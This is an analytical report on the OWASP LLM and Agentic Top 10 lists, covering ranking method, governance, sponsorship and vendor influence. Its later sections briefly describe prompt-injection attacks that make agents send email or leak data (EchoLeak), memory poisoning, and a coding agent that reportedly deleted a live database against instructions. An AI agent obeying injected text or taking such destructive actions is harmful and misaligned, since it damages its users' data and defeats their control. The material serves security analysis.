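The vote counted for about 75% of the ranking and the incident records for about 25%. According to ReversingLabs, the project leaders justified this split by saying that the list is a consensus product and that one noisy year of data should not override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. They considered 25% enough to move an entry "by a tier" where the vote and the records differed widely.

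A low weight was sensible because the records are so uneven. But the choice of 25% looks like a judgement about how much disagreement the project would accept, since the leaders' explanation doesn't rule out 15% or 40%.

Prompt injection is the hardest result to explain. It won the vote but would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's review that quotes the document at length, treats this as the most useful kind of finding in the new edition. At least ten other risks must have ranked above prompt injection on incidents, but the published list contains only nine others. The team must therefore have counted at least one higher-ranked risk that did not get an entry.

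Whether a 75/25 split would keep prompt injection in first place depends on what the project averaged. ReversingLabs, Invicti and Citadelo give the weights without a formula, so the following calculation is only an illustration. Suppose the project averaged ranks, with the lowest score winning:

score = 0.75 × rank in the vote + 0.25 × rank by incidents

Prompt injection was first in the vote and at best eleventh by incidents, so it could score no better than 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. A risk that came second on both would score 2.0 and take first place, and even one that came third on both would beat prompt injection with a score of 3.0.

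Under this formula, prompt injection could come first only if the risk ranked second in the vote was ninth or lower by incidents, the third was sixth or lower, and the fourth was third or lower. That is hard to reconcile with the result for sensitive information disclosure, which finished second. According to Citadelo, it was the only entry near the top on which the vote and the incidents fully agreed. If it was second or third on both, a simple average of ranks would have put it first, so the project probably used some other method.

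Averaging points would give a different result, because points reflect how far one risk beats another. If each risk can earn up to 100 points from the vote and 100 from the incidents, prompt injection would finish on 76.25 with scores of 100 and 5, while a rival with 65 and 100 would finish on 73.75. Under these weights, a risk stays ahead as long as its lead in the vote is more than a third of its deficit on incidents. A landslide in the vote would have been enough to keep prompt injection ahead, and its record in earlier votes makes one quite plausible.

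The leaders mention tiers, so they may instead have sorted the risks into bands and ordered them within each band. They may also have adjusted the result by hand. Citadelo writes that expert opinion kept prompt injection on top, and Invicti writes that it stayed there mainly because of the leaders' explanation for its low count. But ReversingLabs reports that the balance between vote and data determined every final place. If so, the explanation did not affect the ranking, and the leaders offered it to show readers that the result made sense.

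### Why the records contain so little prompt injection

The leaders attribute the low count to what they call the "defence effect". Infosecurity Magazine quotes the document: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Patel gave ReversingLabs the same explanation.

Wilson recalled in Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Warns of Growing Data Exposure Risk from AI* that there were almost no commercial tools for securing language models when work on the first list began in spring 2023. By November 2024, he saw a healthy and growing market. Companies have been buying defences, and prompt injection is the risk they have heard most about.

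It is less clear that the defences work well enough to explain the missing incidents. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them, and that people in the field now regard prompt injection as unavoidable. The 2026 edition advises readers to assume that the model will be fooled. If attackers are ahead, one would expect some of their successes to be reported. The leaders could reply that good design limits the damage, so a successful injection often leads to nothing worth reporting. That is possible, but it would not mean that few injections succeed.

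Sensitive information disclosure ranked high on incidents as well as in the vote, even though companies have at least as much reason to fight data leaks as prompt injection. Privacy was a leading concern in the survey, and leaks bring regulators and lawsuits. If heavy spending on defence kept a risk out of public databases, it should have kept this one out too. Defence would have to work much better against injection than against leaks, and it is hard to see why it would, since nobody claims to have solved prompt injection.

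A rival explanation is that public databases record prompt injection poorly. Wilson's remark to Mello about CVE descriptions is direct evidence for this. However, he was speaking about language models in general, two years before the new edition, and the work with MITRE may have improved matters since. His comparison with SQL injection is more specific. If every model is open to prompt injection to some degree, it makes little sense to report it as a flaw in one product, and a researcher is more likely to report what the product allowed the injected instructions to do.

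Classification could also cause prompt injection to be undercounted. Infosecurity Magazine describes prompt injection as a route to other harms, including the disclosure of sensitive information. Citadelo gives the example of a tool that only needs to read and summarise email but can also send it. An attacker who injects instructions into a message could make the tool send mail on a user's behalf. This would be both prompt injection and excessive agency, but if a report describes only the unauthorised email, a classifier that has to choose one category will probably choose excessive agency. In that case, some of the missing injections are already in the data, classified under the entries that rank just below prompt injection.

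The recording problem seems the better explanation. It needs no assumption about how well the defences work, and it accounts for the high count of data leaks, which the defence effect doesn't explain. The evidence is thin, though, and both could be true. Practitioners may also overrate prompt injection because it is famous. Citadelo writes that the exploitation of prompt injection in production is becoming "increasingly rare", but one total isn't enough to establish a trend.

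The team could draw a few hundred records from the categories for leaks and unauthorised actions, trace each one back to how the attacker got in, and count how many began with an injected instruction. A high share would support the recording problem as the explanation. To test the defence effect, the team would need figures that public databases don't hold, such as how many attempts companies block and how often attacks succeed against products with weak protection.

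### Misinformation and excessive agency

Misinformation, by contrast, ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident data, the widest gap of that kind that Invicti found in the document. The leaders explain this by saying that a wrong answer used to mislead one reader but may now trigger a tool or end up in a program. Invicti gives the hypothetical example of an engineer who spends three hours looking for a nonexistent critical flaw reported by an assistant.

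Where the vote and the records disagreed, the leaders explained away the low count for prompt injection as an effect of good defences but accepted the high count for misinformation as a correction to the vote. Both decisions may be right, but with this much freedom to interpret, almost any pattern in the data could have supported the final list. Under a stricter procedure, the leaders would have stated beforehand which gaps would count against the vote and which against the records.

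Misinformation rose from ninth to seventh, which Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* attributes to the incident data. Mend.io, a sponsor of the project, attributes the larger rise of unbounded consumption to the vote, as companies began to notice the cost of AI on their invoices. Comparing the editions can't show exactly how much the data contributed, because that would require each risk's place in the 2026 vote alone. Practitioners might have moved misinformation up or down a place without the incident data.

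Mend.io also concludes that the most expensive failures are those with no attacker. The ranking can't support that, because it is based on how often misinformation appears in the records. A frequent failure may cost little, such as three wasted hours, while a single stolen customer database can ruin a company.

Expert judgement and the records both supported excessive agency. Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity backs the project, said in OWASP's release that the two agreed most clearly on this risk. Citadelo reports that OWASP was most confident about sensitive information disclosure, and Invicti gives both entries that distinction. The records probably support both as serious risks, and it matters little which one matched expert judgement more closely.

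Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, does not accept the higher ranking. He told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs considerable freedom to find and repair its own weaknesses, and that restricting it for safety will leave it less secure. He would rather invest in detecting failures quickly than in adding approval steps. His argument has some force for systems that maintain software, where a quick repair can prevent an attack, but much less for a customer service assistant, which has no need to repair anything.

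The leaders' main recommendation is to stop trying to build a model that can't be fooled and to build the surrounding system so that "nothing important breaks" when it is. They believe the incident data let them support this with evidence for the first time. The records show that language models fail in ways that cause harm. To show that containment reduces the harm, the team would have to compare applications that limit their models with applications that don't, and a collection of failures doesn't allow that comparison. Dave Hayes of the software company FusionAuth gave ReversingLabs a better, practical argument for containment when he said that an agent with access to a single record can't give away the whole database, however badly someone has fooled it.

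## Who governs and pays for the GenAI Security Project

Steve Wilson and Rock Lambros, who led the 2026 edition, both work for companies that sell security software, as do some of the other volunteers. A number of vendors have also paid to sponsor the project since November 2024. Under the project's written rules, paying doesn't earn a vote but contributing can, and a vendor can pay its employees to contribute.

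### Who has a vote

The OWASP GenAI Security Project sets out its governance rules on its *Project Governance* page. They follow a model from open-source software, in which people gain authority by contributing. The project's leaders discussed new governance structures at a meeting on 26 March 2025 (OWASP GenAI Security Project, *Ep.33 Meeting Mar 26 2025*, 2025), nearly two years after Wilson started the list.

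Anyone may join the project, write, comment and propose changes, even without OWASP membership. Only three groups have binding votes: the project's board, the core team that manages the project, and the initiative leads, who each run a working group on one subject. The project's board is separate from the OWASP Foundation's board, which OWASP's members elect.

| Group | How people join | Term | Who can remove them |
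|---|---|---|---|
| Project board | The current board and core team elect them | Two years, staggered | Two-thirds of the board |
| Core team | The board appoints them, or they lead an approved initiative | None fixed, ideally one year | Two-thirds of the board |
| Initiative leads | The board and core team approve their proposal | None fixed | Two-thirds of the core team or of the board |

Existing voters therefore decide who else gets a vote, and ordinary contributors can't vote anyone out. This protects a technical document from people who join only to swing a decision, but leaders could also stay in office after losing the contributors' confidence.

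The contributors could still leave and continue the Top 10 from its latest edition. The project publishes its documents under the Creative Commons licence CC BY-SA 4.0, which lets anyone copy, adapt and sell them, provided they credit the source and share their adaptations on the same terms. The contributors could not call the result an OWASP list, because the name is a registered trademark of the OWASP Foundation. Without the name, few auditors or buyers would have a reason to cite the list.

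The board can change the rules alone. Amendments proposed by anyone else need the core team's review and then the board's approval. The same page also says the core team's duties include approving changes to the governance model, which is hard to reconcile with the board's power to act "unilaterally".

Most decisions never reach a vote. Under a policy of lazy consensus, a member posts a proposal on Slack, waits at least 72 hours and goes ahead if nobody objects. If people object and can't agree, the dispute goes to the initiative lead, then the core team and finally the board. Questions of strategy or legal standing always need a vote. The project chose 72 hours so that people in every time zone could reply, but a volunteer who checks Slack once a week can easily miss a decision, while someone whose employer pays them to follow the project is less likely to miss one.

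It is unclear whether the rules on binding votes apply to the votes behind the 2025 and 2026 rankings. If they do, most of those votes were only advisory, and the leaders could have set them aside. There is no sign that the leaders did so, but the project could resolve the question by stating who decides the entries.

### From a proposal to a published guide

A volunteer who wants the project to write a new guide, for example on securing voice assistants, raises the idea on Slack and then fills in a proposal of one or two pages. The proposal covers the goals, the planned publications, a timetable, the people who will do the work and any costs. Every proposal should include a version that costs nothing. This limits what a sponsor could gain by threatening to withdraw its money, because the group has already worked out how to manage without it.

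The core team reviews the proposal, normally within four weeks, and may ask for changes. It checks that the subject fits the project's aims and that enough people have signed up to meet the deadlines. The volunteer then posts the final version in the core team's Slack channel, and the core team and the board have 72 hours to vote. The proposal passes with a simple majority.

Silence counts as agreement under lazy consensus but counts against a proposal at the electronic voting stage, where the general rule requires a majority of everyone entitled to vote. If 20 people could vote and only ten did, the guide on voice assistants would fail even if all ten supported it.

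If the proposal passes, the volunteer becomes an initiative lead and gains a binding vote. The lead reports to the core team every two weeks. The lead can also ask a panel of outside experts to check the work, but the rules don't require this review. Each publication typically takes four sprints (short, fixed periods of work), according to the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Becoming a Project Contributor* page. The finished guide names its significant contributors.

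Contributors give the project a permanent right to publish their text under an open licence when they add it, without signing an agreement. The project assumes that contributors own what they write, although many employment contracts give ownership to the employer. This seems to have worried few people so far. According to a slide deck for the OWASP board, OWASP's staff got two replies when they asked project leaders on Slack about contributor agreements and funding.

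The project's work on AI agents is an example of an initiative. The group had published a threat guide by February 2025, and it released the Agentic Top 10 on 10 December. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Resources, Initiatives* page credits more than 100 "industry leaders" with input. The initiative began before the March 2025 governance meeting, so it may not have gone through every step of the current procedure.

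### How the project became a flagship

OWASP gives a small number of its projects "flagship" status. On 25 February 2025, Steve Springett, then vice chair of the foundation's board, asked OWASP's project committee to review the LLM Top 10 and the AI Exchange, which writes a separate guide to AI security (Springett, 2025, mailing-list thread *Flagship status for two AI projects*). At the time, the LLM list had "lab" status and the AI Exchange had "incubator" status, the lowest level.

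Scott Clinton, who leads the GenAI project with Wilson, offered the committee an updated "project business review". He wrote that the project had gained five sponsors in a month, that its following on Slack, LinkedIn and its newsletter had passed 10,000, and that people were downloading its publications more than 1,000 times a day. These figures are evidence of demand for the guidance but have little bearing on whether it is correct.

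The committee declined to judge either project. Björn Kimminich reported on 27 February that flagship status was "a board decision exclusively" because of "strategic or political factors being in play" that the committee knew too little about. Kimminich didn't name the factors, but OWASP's director of projects had given a clue about the AI Exchange in a message the day before, which mentioned "standardization / legislative reasons" for expecting the project to attract attention. There is no similar clue for the GenAI project, though its growth and success with sponsors are obvious candidates.

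Springett disagreed, citing the committee's charter, under which the committee evaluates requests for flagship status and makes recommendations to the board. He wrote that if the committee lacked the necessary insight, OWASP should remove that sentence from the charter, and he would propose both promotions to the board himself.

OWASP (2025) announced the GenAI project's promotion to flagship status and its new name on 27 March. Andrew van der Stock, the foundation's director, said that promotion required a board vote "after a thorough evaluation" and that a flagship had to be mature, active and strategic to OWASP's mission. The committee had not taken up the evaluation its charter assigned to it, so the board or the staff presumably carried one out. The OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* confirms that the other project became a flagship in the same month.

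The committee did influence the name. It had objected to calling the whole project a "Top 10" when the list was only one of several publications, and Clinton told it that the name changed in response. The promotion is a sign that OWASP's leaders considered the project important to OWASP, but it gives a buyer or auditor no evidence of a technical review of the list.

### What sponsors pay and what they get

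The sponsorship programme started in November 2024, on the day the 2025 edition came out. OWASP said that the foundation could give the project only limited resources. The first eleven sponsors included Palo Alto Networks, Snyk and HiddenLayer. Nine more companies joined in April 2025 (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2025), and another eight followed in March 2026 (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2026).

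The price depends on the sponsor's size. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Sponsorship Comittment* page lists these annual rates:

| Level | More than 1,000 employees | Up to 1,000 employees | Startup with under $30 million in venture funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | $35,000 | $25,000 | $22,500 |
| Silver | $15,000 | $10,000 | $7,500 |

OWASP's *Partnership Opportunities* page lists silver status with the whole foundation at $5,000 a year and gold at $15,000. A large company pays three times as much for silver status with the GenAI Security Project alone as it would for silver status with all of OWASP. Vendors evidently value being associated with guidance on AI.

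The benefits listed on the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Become A Sponsor* page are mostly publicity. A sponsor gets its logo on the website and in every document the project produces, a page of its own, discounts at events, joint webinars, access to media partners, and badges for its own website and publications. The money pays for operations, outreach, education and some of the research, such as the project's data-gathering initiative. Sponsors may therefore have helped pay for the incident data behind the 2026 ranking, although the project publishes no breakdown.

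The project says that sponsorship "does not impact project governance" and that it designed the sponsorship programme with its commitment to "industry neutrality" in mind. The written rules are consistent with this, as they don't reserve any seat or vote for sponsors, unlike those of the fee-funded consortia that work on the same subject.

If another company buys a sponsor, the annual fee rises to match the size of the combined company, and it can't go down again. This clause matters because takeovers are common in this young market. By March 2026 larger security firms had bought five former sponsors, including three of the original eleven, Lakera (bought by Check Point), Pangea (CrowdStrike) and Prompt Security (SentinelOne). In its press release, the project presents these deals as a sign that its frameworks shaped the market, but they are better evidence that large vendors wanted AI security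 products, as they might well have done without a Top 10.

### The open letter and the accounts

OWASP's project leaders had been asking for more money since before the LLM list existed. In February 2023 a group of them wrote an open letter to the foundation's board. Two board members signed it, Glenn ten Cate and OWASP's founder, Mark Curphey, as did the entire core team of ZAP (2023), a widely used security testing tool. Most of that team worked on ZAP in their own time and competed with companies that had tens or hundreds of staff.

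The agenda of OWASP's *February 2023 Public Board / Leaders' Meeting* (2023) lists five demands. The signatories wanted a published plan with funding for the main projects, better infrastructure, and more active management of projects and local chapters. They wanted companies, governments and major sponsors to have more access to OWASP's governance, which they thought was possible "with vendor independence". They estimated that the projects needed $5 million to $10 million a year to pay for developers, community managers and other staff.

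Van der Stock replied for the foundation in early March. Security Boulevard's *Is a Project Exodus From OWASP Looming?* (2023) found the reply short on detail, though it did say that OWASP had spent twice as much on projects as on chapters in 2022. OWASP's *March 2023 Videoconference* (2023) minutes record that Curphey asked each board member what had to change so that the foundation could respond to the letter, and then resigned. The SAMM project, which helps companies assess how well they build secure software, requested $800,000 over four years to add to its team of volunteers, according to OWASP's *April 2023 Agenda/Minutes* (2023). ZAP left OWASP that August.

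The sum in the letter was far more than the foundation could afford. OWASP's *Management Report* (2025) puts the foundation's total income in 2025, mostly from conferences, at $4.59 million, so even the lower figure would have taken all of it. The GenAI project has partly avoided the problem by raising its own money. It has not adopted the letter's proposal to give major sponsors more access to governance.

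OWASP publishes one figure for donations to all its projects together:

| Period | Donations to all projects |
|---|---|
| 2024 | $235,169 |
| 2025 | $500,720 |
| January–May 2025 | $121,291 |
| January–May 2026 | $266,020 |
| 2026, full-year budget | $583,000 |

The figures for 2026 and for the first five months of 2025 come from OWASP's *Management Report* (2026). The sponsorship programme probably explains much of the growth. The minutes of OWASP's *March 2026 Videoconference* (2026) list the GenAI project as one of two examples of projects raising and spending larger amounts, and record that the board discussed giving such projects separate accounts. The report for May still had only the combined figure.

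At the listed rates, the 20 sponsors announced by April 2025 would have paid roughly $150,000 to $700,000 a year in total, depending on their size and sponsorship level. If OWASP records sponsorships as project donations, the actual figure for 2025 must have been below $500,720, because that total includes donations to other projects. That is a lot for a volunteer project that must be able to work without a budget, but it would pay for only a handful of full-time staff.

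Members elect the foundation's board, but individual membership dues came to $236,284 in 2025, less than half of what donors gave to projects. General corporate support for the foundation fell that year from about $501,000 to $347,000. Some companies may have moved their money to a project that gave them better publicity, though the accounts don't identify the donors.

These accounts are unaudited. OWASP's *Finance & governance* page has a section for audited statements from 2022 onwards, but the section is empty. The combined figures are good enough to show the trend, but an outsider can't use them to check how the GenAI project spends its sponsors' money.

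### Vendors among the leaders and authors

Wilson sits on the project's board and is chief AI and product officer at the security company Exabeam, according to OWASP. Lambros is director of AI standards and governance at Zenity, which sells security for AI agents and backs the project. Clinton has several board and advisory roles with technology companies, which SC Media's *Scott Clinton* profile doesn't name.

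The core team's employers are more mixed. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Core Team Member* page has biographies of eight people. Two of them, Lambros and Cybeats co-founder Dmitry Raidman, work for security vendors. Two work for the software company SAP, one for Salesforce and one for the health insurer UnitedHealth Group. Another is an auditor at an unnamed multinational, and the eighth biography gives no employer.

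SAP and Salesforce sell software with AI features, so they may prefer guidance that they can follow at a reasonable cost, while security vendors gain if customers think they need more protection. Involving both kinds of company is some safeguard, but the rules don't limit how many votes one company's employees can hold.

Several sponsors also help to write the guidance. When the programme started, Lasso Security said it was proud to "sponsor and contribute", and PromptArmor said it was contributing its threat research. In March 2026, NeuralTrust called itself a sponsor of and contributor to the Agentic Top 10. Fujitsu said it had contributed to OWASP's guidelines and used the project's work to develop its own scanning products. An engineering leader at Straiker, which sells security for AI agents, is an active contributor, and the company hosted a party for the project at the RSA security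 conference in March 2026.

Even if sponsorship buys no votes, as the project says, sponsors can still have influence through their staff. The rules reward sustained participation, which a company can provide by paying an engineer to spend a day a week on the project. A developer at a hospital or a small charity may know as much about the risks but will rarely have the time.

Competition between vendors makes it hard for any one of them to skew the list towards its own product. It does less to prevent a bias they share, and all of them benefit if buyers regard AI as dangerous and if the risks are ones a product can reduce. The best evidence against such a bias is the list's advice to assume that the model will be fooled, which companies selling prompt filters would be unlikely to choose. That advice is better suited to companies that sell controls on what an agent can do.

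### The directory of security products

The project also runs a directory of products, the *AI Security Landscape*. The *OWASP Gen AI Security Project Charter* lists updating the directory every quarter as an objective and also includes the task of maintaining the Top 10. The directory contains 238 commercial products and 40 open-source ones, including several from sponsors such as Straiker and NeuralTrust. Visitors can sort the entries by the risks in the 2023 or 2025 edition of the LLM Top 10, or by those in the Agentic Top 10.

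A vendor gets into the directory by filling in a form. According to the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP LLM Top 10 Solutions Landscape Submission* page, the project reviews each entry for accuracy and rejects descriptions that mention competing products. The page doesn't require anyone to test the product. Some descriptions read like advertisements. Fiddler AI's entry includes the phrase "the industry's fastest guardrails", and Alice's refers to the world's largest dataset of its kind. A volunteer probably didn't check either claim.

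The directory carries a notice that it is neither comprehensive nor "an endorsement". Vendors don't always mention this. Mindgard (2025), a company that tests AI systems, announced in a press release that OWASP's guide to the same market had "recognized" it. A buyer could easily mistake that for a judgement of quality. The project also publishes criteria for evaluating vendors that test AI systems by attacking them, which are more useful to buyers.

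A free directory helps people find out what tools exist, and including open-source tools gives them an alternative to buying. But the directory also ties the Top 10 more closely to the market. A new Top 10 entry can become a new heading for vendors to list their products under, which gives vendors a commercial reason to care about how the entry is worded. OWASP had a public argument about this kind of incentive in 2017.

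### The 2017 dispute over the web Top 10

In April 2017 OWASP published a draft of a new web Top 10 with two new entries. Some critics objected mildly to the tenth, on unprotected APIs (the interfaces through which programs exchange data), because they thought the other entries already covered it. Most of the objections were to the seventh, A7 or "insufficient attack protection", under which a web application was at risk if it couldn't detect and block attacks.

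Contrast Security sold a product that did this, and its chief technology officer, Jeff Williams, was still involved in the Top 10. A blogger at juerkkil.iki.fi wrote in *OWASP Top10 2017 draft released* (2017) that Contrast had lobbied A7 onto the list, but gave no direct evidence beyond a link to another article. According to TechBeacon's *OWASP's Top Ten update*, other vendors cared too because many security products use the Top 10 to classify the flaws they find and have to change when the list does.

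Waratek made the most persuasive case against A7, because it sold the same kind of product as Contrast and admitted that it could benefit from it. It argued that the Top 10 was a list of known risks, and that lacking a product or process is not a vulnerability. OWASP had other lists where the advice would fit better. Waratek also said that even the appearance of a conflict of interest threatened OWASP's credibility, and it asked for an entry based on measurable data instead.

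Contrast Security's *Adding "A7: Insufficient Attack Protection" to the OWASP Top 10* acknowledged strong feelings about the draft and its author's role in the project. The post said respected people had taken both sides, invited critics to join in, and noted the project was already revising the draft.

OWASP did not find that anyone had broken its rules. In a blog post (OWASP, 2017), the staff member in charge of its projects called the draft the most open release so far. The project had publicly requested data in May 2016, posted the data on GitHub, and published the draft for comment before finalizing it. The staff member added that every edition has "perceived winners and losers", depending on which problems vendors think their products solve. Anyone who suspected a violation could file a complaint. The project leader, Dave Wichers, would hold working sessions on the list in London in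 June.

This reply dealt well with the openness of the process but didn't address Waratek's worry about how the entry looked. Publishing data could not remove that worry while people from a company that stood to gain were helping to write the list.

The final version came out in November without A7 or the entry on APIs. Paganini (2017), in *2017 OWASP Top 10 Final Release is out, what's new?*, reported that it drew on data from 23 contributors about more than 114,000 applications. OWASP gave seventh place to cross-site scripting, a well-known flaw, and tenth place to "insufficient logging and monitoring". The logging entry keeps part of the idea behind A7, because a company has to notice an attack before it can respond, but a company can keep logs without buying the type of product Contrast sells. Contrast remained among the companies that supplied data, according to OWASP's *Top 10-2017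 Acknowledgements* (2017).

The outcome was good, and it depended on OWASP publishing a draft that outsiders could criticize while there was still time to change it. Waratek's distinction is also useful for checking the newer list. All ten entries in the 2026 LLM Top 10 describe something that can go wrong, such as leaked data or an agent with too many permissions, rather than the absence of a protective product.

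### Conflict-of-interest rules

OWASP's *Antitrust Policy for Board of Directors* requires members of the foundation's board to disclose any conflict of interest and take no part in discussing or voting on the matter. Each member signs an agreement to follow this rule and can lose their seat for breaking it. The foundation repeats the rule in its minutes, and nobody disclosed a conflict at the March 2026 meeting.

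The GenAI project's governance rules do not require anyone to declare an interest before a vote, although the project's board approves budgets and settles disputes, and its leaders come from companies with a direct interest in the results. OWASP's code of ethics applies to all its projects, but it is too general to replace such a requirement.

The duty would matter for an entry like excessive agency. That entry ranks higher in the 2026 edition, which Lambros helped to lead, and the rise benefits companies like Zenity that sell controls for agents. The vote and the incident records agreed on this risk, so there is no reason to think Zenity's interest caused the rise. But the project's rules didn't require Lambros to declare that interest or to leave decisions about the entry to someone else.

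## The agentic Top 10 and how vendors cite the lists

In December 2025 OWASP published a separate Top 10 list of security risks for AI agents, which plan and act through tools. Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and other vendors soon began publishing documents that match their products to its entries. These documents show that vendors find the lists useful, but they are much weaker evidence that the products work.

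### A year's work

OWASP dates the launch of its Agentic Security Initiative to December 2024. The group published its first threat guide in February 2025, followed by guides on secure development, governance and threat modelling (working out in advance how someone might attack a system). John Sotiropoulos, a member of the core group behind the first LLM list, chaired the agentic Top 10, and Keren Katz of the security company Tenable was co-lead.

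OWASP (2025) credited more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies in its press release of 10 December. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) wrote of hundreds of contributors and thousands of comments in the launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. The higher figure may include people who only commented on a draft. In the slides *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026) names Airbus, JPMorgan and the bank ABN AMRO among the organisations the group consulted. These companies mostly buy security products, so consulting them helped balance the vendors' input.

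A board of experts also reviewed the list. It included Apostol Vassilev of NIST, two researchers from the Alan Turing Institute, two members of Microsoft's AI red team (staff who attack their own company's systems to find weaknesses), and engineers from Cisco and Oracle. The press release also lists the European Commission among the institutions represented, but none of the eleven reviewers on OWASP's *Agentic Security Initiative* page is from the Commission. The claim may refer to Alejandro Saucedo, who works for the retailer Zalando and whom Sotiropoulos's slides describe as an adviser to the EU. Two of the eleven, Scott Clinton and Steve Wilson, lead the GenAI project itself, so the board was not entirely independent. A reviewer's participation also does not mean that their employer adopted the list.

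### The ten risks

Each code begins with ASI, for Agentic Security Initiative. The last column gives the real case, if any, that the launch post named for each risk.

| Entry | What goes wrong | Case named at launch |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | Someone plants instructions that turn the agent towards a different goal. | EchoLeak |
| ASI02 Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent does harm with a tool that it has permission to use. | Amazon Q |
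| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | The agent acts with credentials or permissions that its task doesn't call for. | – |
| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | The agent loads a malicious or compromised tool, model or plugin. | GitHub MCP exploit |
| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs code that nobody meant it to run. | AutoGPT |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | An attacker corrupts stored information that the agent relies on later. | Gemini memory attack |
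| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | Someone forges, alters or intercepts messages between agents. | – |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | One fault spreads through connected agents and systems. | – |
| ASI09 Human–agent trust exploitation | A person believes a misleading agent and approves something harmful. | – |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | A compromised or misaligned agent departs from its purpose and does harm. | Replit |

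Sotiropoulos and his co-authors wrote of the ten that "these are not theoretical risks", but they named a case for only six, and not all six involved documented harm. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 publicly reported agent failures and vulnerabilities, describes two of the six. In EchoLeak, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant send out private data without the user clicking on anything in the message. The registry classifies this as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer. It classifies the Replit case, in which a coding agent reportedly deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing, as real harm.

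Sotiropoulos's slides illustrate cascading failures with a scenario in which one security agent misclassifies ordinary traffic as an attack, other agents accept the false alarm, and together they shut down a healthy network. This could well happen, and designers should consider it in advance, but it is still a forecast.

### Where one list ends and the other begins

Rock Lambros, one of the contributors, said in OWASP's release that security for language models had concentrated on single interactions with a model, while the new list deals with models that "plan, persist, and delegate" across systems. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026*, a guide from the security vendor Akto, similarly recommends the LLM list for risks in the model and the application, and the agentic list for autonomous actions, delegated identities, memory and work that several agents share.

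The LLM Top 10 covers most of what developers need to think about when a shop's chatbot only answers questions about delivery times. If they let it issue refunds, remember customers and pass difficult cases to another agent, they need the agentic Top 10 as well as the LLM Top 10, because the chatbot still has all its old risks.

The lists still overlap. Prompt injection, first on the LLM list, is the usual way to carry out agent goal hijacking, first on the agentic list. Both lists have a supply chain entry. The LLM list's entry on excessive agency is very close to the agentic list's central advice, "least agency". TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains this as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks.

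The agentic entries also overlap with one another. TechRepublic describes a chain in which a hijacked goal leads to tool misuse, then to cascading failures and finally to misplaced human trust. Such combinations are common in Kumar and colleagues' data. They judged 451 of their 487 records to be within the list's scope and assigned them 964 codes, an average of 2.14 each, with 350 records receiving more than one. The researchers used fixed rules to assign some of the codes, and their employer sells agent security products, but the overlap is too large for either fact to explain.

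If one attack falls under three entries, a vendor can add one control that blocks it and claim to address all three.

### The Agent Control Standard

OWASP announced in September 2026 that the GenAI project had received a donated technical specification called the Agent Control Standard. According to Forkast, the security company Zenity originally developed it. BriefGlance's *Agent Control Standard Unveils Open Framework for AI Agent Governance* names Lambros and Michael Bargury, both of Zenity, among the coordinators. Version 0.1.0 came out on 27 May under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change the standard.

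OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* specifies hooks, points in an agent's work where the platform running it must let other software step in. The standard's page describes safety policies that operate through these hooks while the agent is running and that a company can move from one agent platform to another. For example, if a company forbids its agents to email confidential files to outsiders, a policy program on a platform with the right hook could check each email before the agent sends it and block any that break the rule. The company could then apply the same policy on another vendor's platform without rewriting it.

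A Top 10 list warns developers that an agent may misuse its email tool. The standard specifies the hooks that a platform maker should build so that customers can prevent such misuse. In principle, a tester can check whether a platform calls those hooks, but nobody can run a similar check against an entry in an awareness document. Even so, a platform could implement every hook correctly and still run a useless policy.

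Even the claim that a platform supports the standard will need some explanation. *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents*, by Pillar Security, a vendor that contributed to the standard, describes optional layers for functions such as tracking data and keeping an inventory of components. Two platforms could therefore both support the standard and offer quite different protection. Microsoft also publishes a rival with the same initials, the Agent Control Specification, which likewise defines where and how policies apply to an agent.

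The launch release for the Agent Control Standard stated that no single company "owns, controls or commercially gates the specification", though the release on Business Wire listed Zenity under its contacts. The donation makes the statement easier to believe, but it also means that Zenity supplied the project's specification for controlling agents after its chief technology officer had reviewed the list of risks that its products address. The standard may still be good, and buyers will be able to judge it better once Zenity's competitors have built products on it.

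### What the vendors' own documents show

In the launch post, Sotiropoulos and his co-authors wrote that Microsoft and NVIDIA had cited the initiative's earlier guides, that products from Amazon Web Services (AWS) referred to its threat guide or built it in, and that GoDaddy was already using its proposal for naming agents. None of this concerned the Top 10, which was only just coming out. In OWASP's press release, Matt Saner of AWS confirms that the company contributed to the project and values its frameworks, but he mentions no product that uses them. The claims about NVIDIA and GoDaddy are the project's own account of its success and deserve the same caution as any publisher's list of adopters.

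Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*, a blog post from shortly before May 2026, summarises the ten risks and attaches their codes to features of two products, Copilot Studio, for building agents, and Agent 365, for supervising them. For example, an agent built in Copilot Studio can't change its own logic unless someone republishes it, and Microsoft lists this restriction under rogue agents.

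Some of Microsoft's controls match the risks more closely than others. For insecure communication between agents, Microsoft says a customer can disable or restrict an agent, which would limit the damage from a forged message but wouldn't help the receiving agent recognise it. For human–agent trust exploitation, Microsoft offers controls against data leaks, which wouldn't stop an agent from persuading a clerk to approve a fraudulent payment. The post defines memory and context poisoning but offers no control for it, although it links to a separate summary that Microsoft says maps every risk. Two Microsoft employees sat on the review board, so the post is weaker evidence of the list's standing than an outsider's citation would be.

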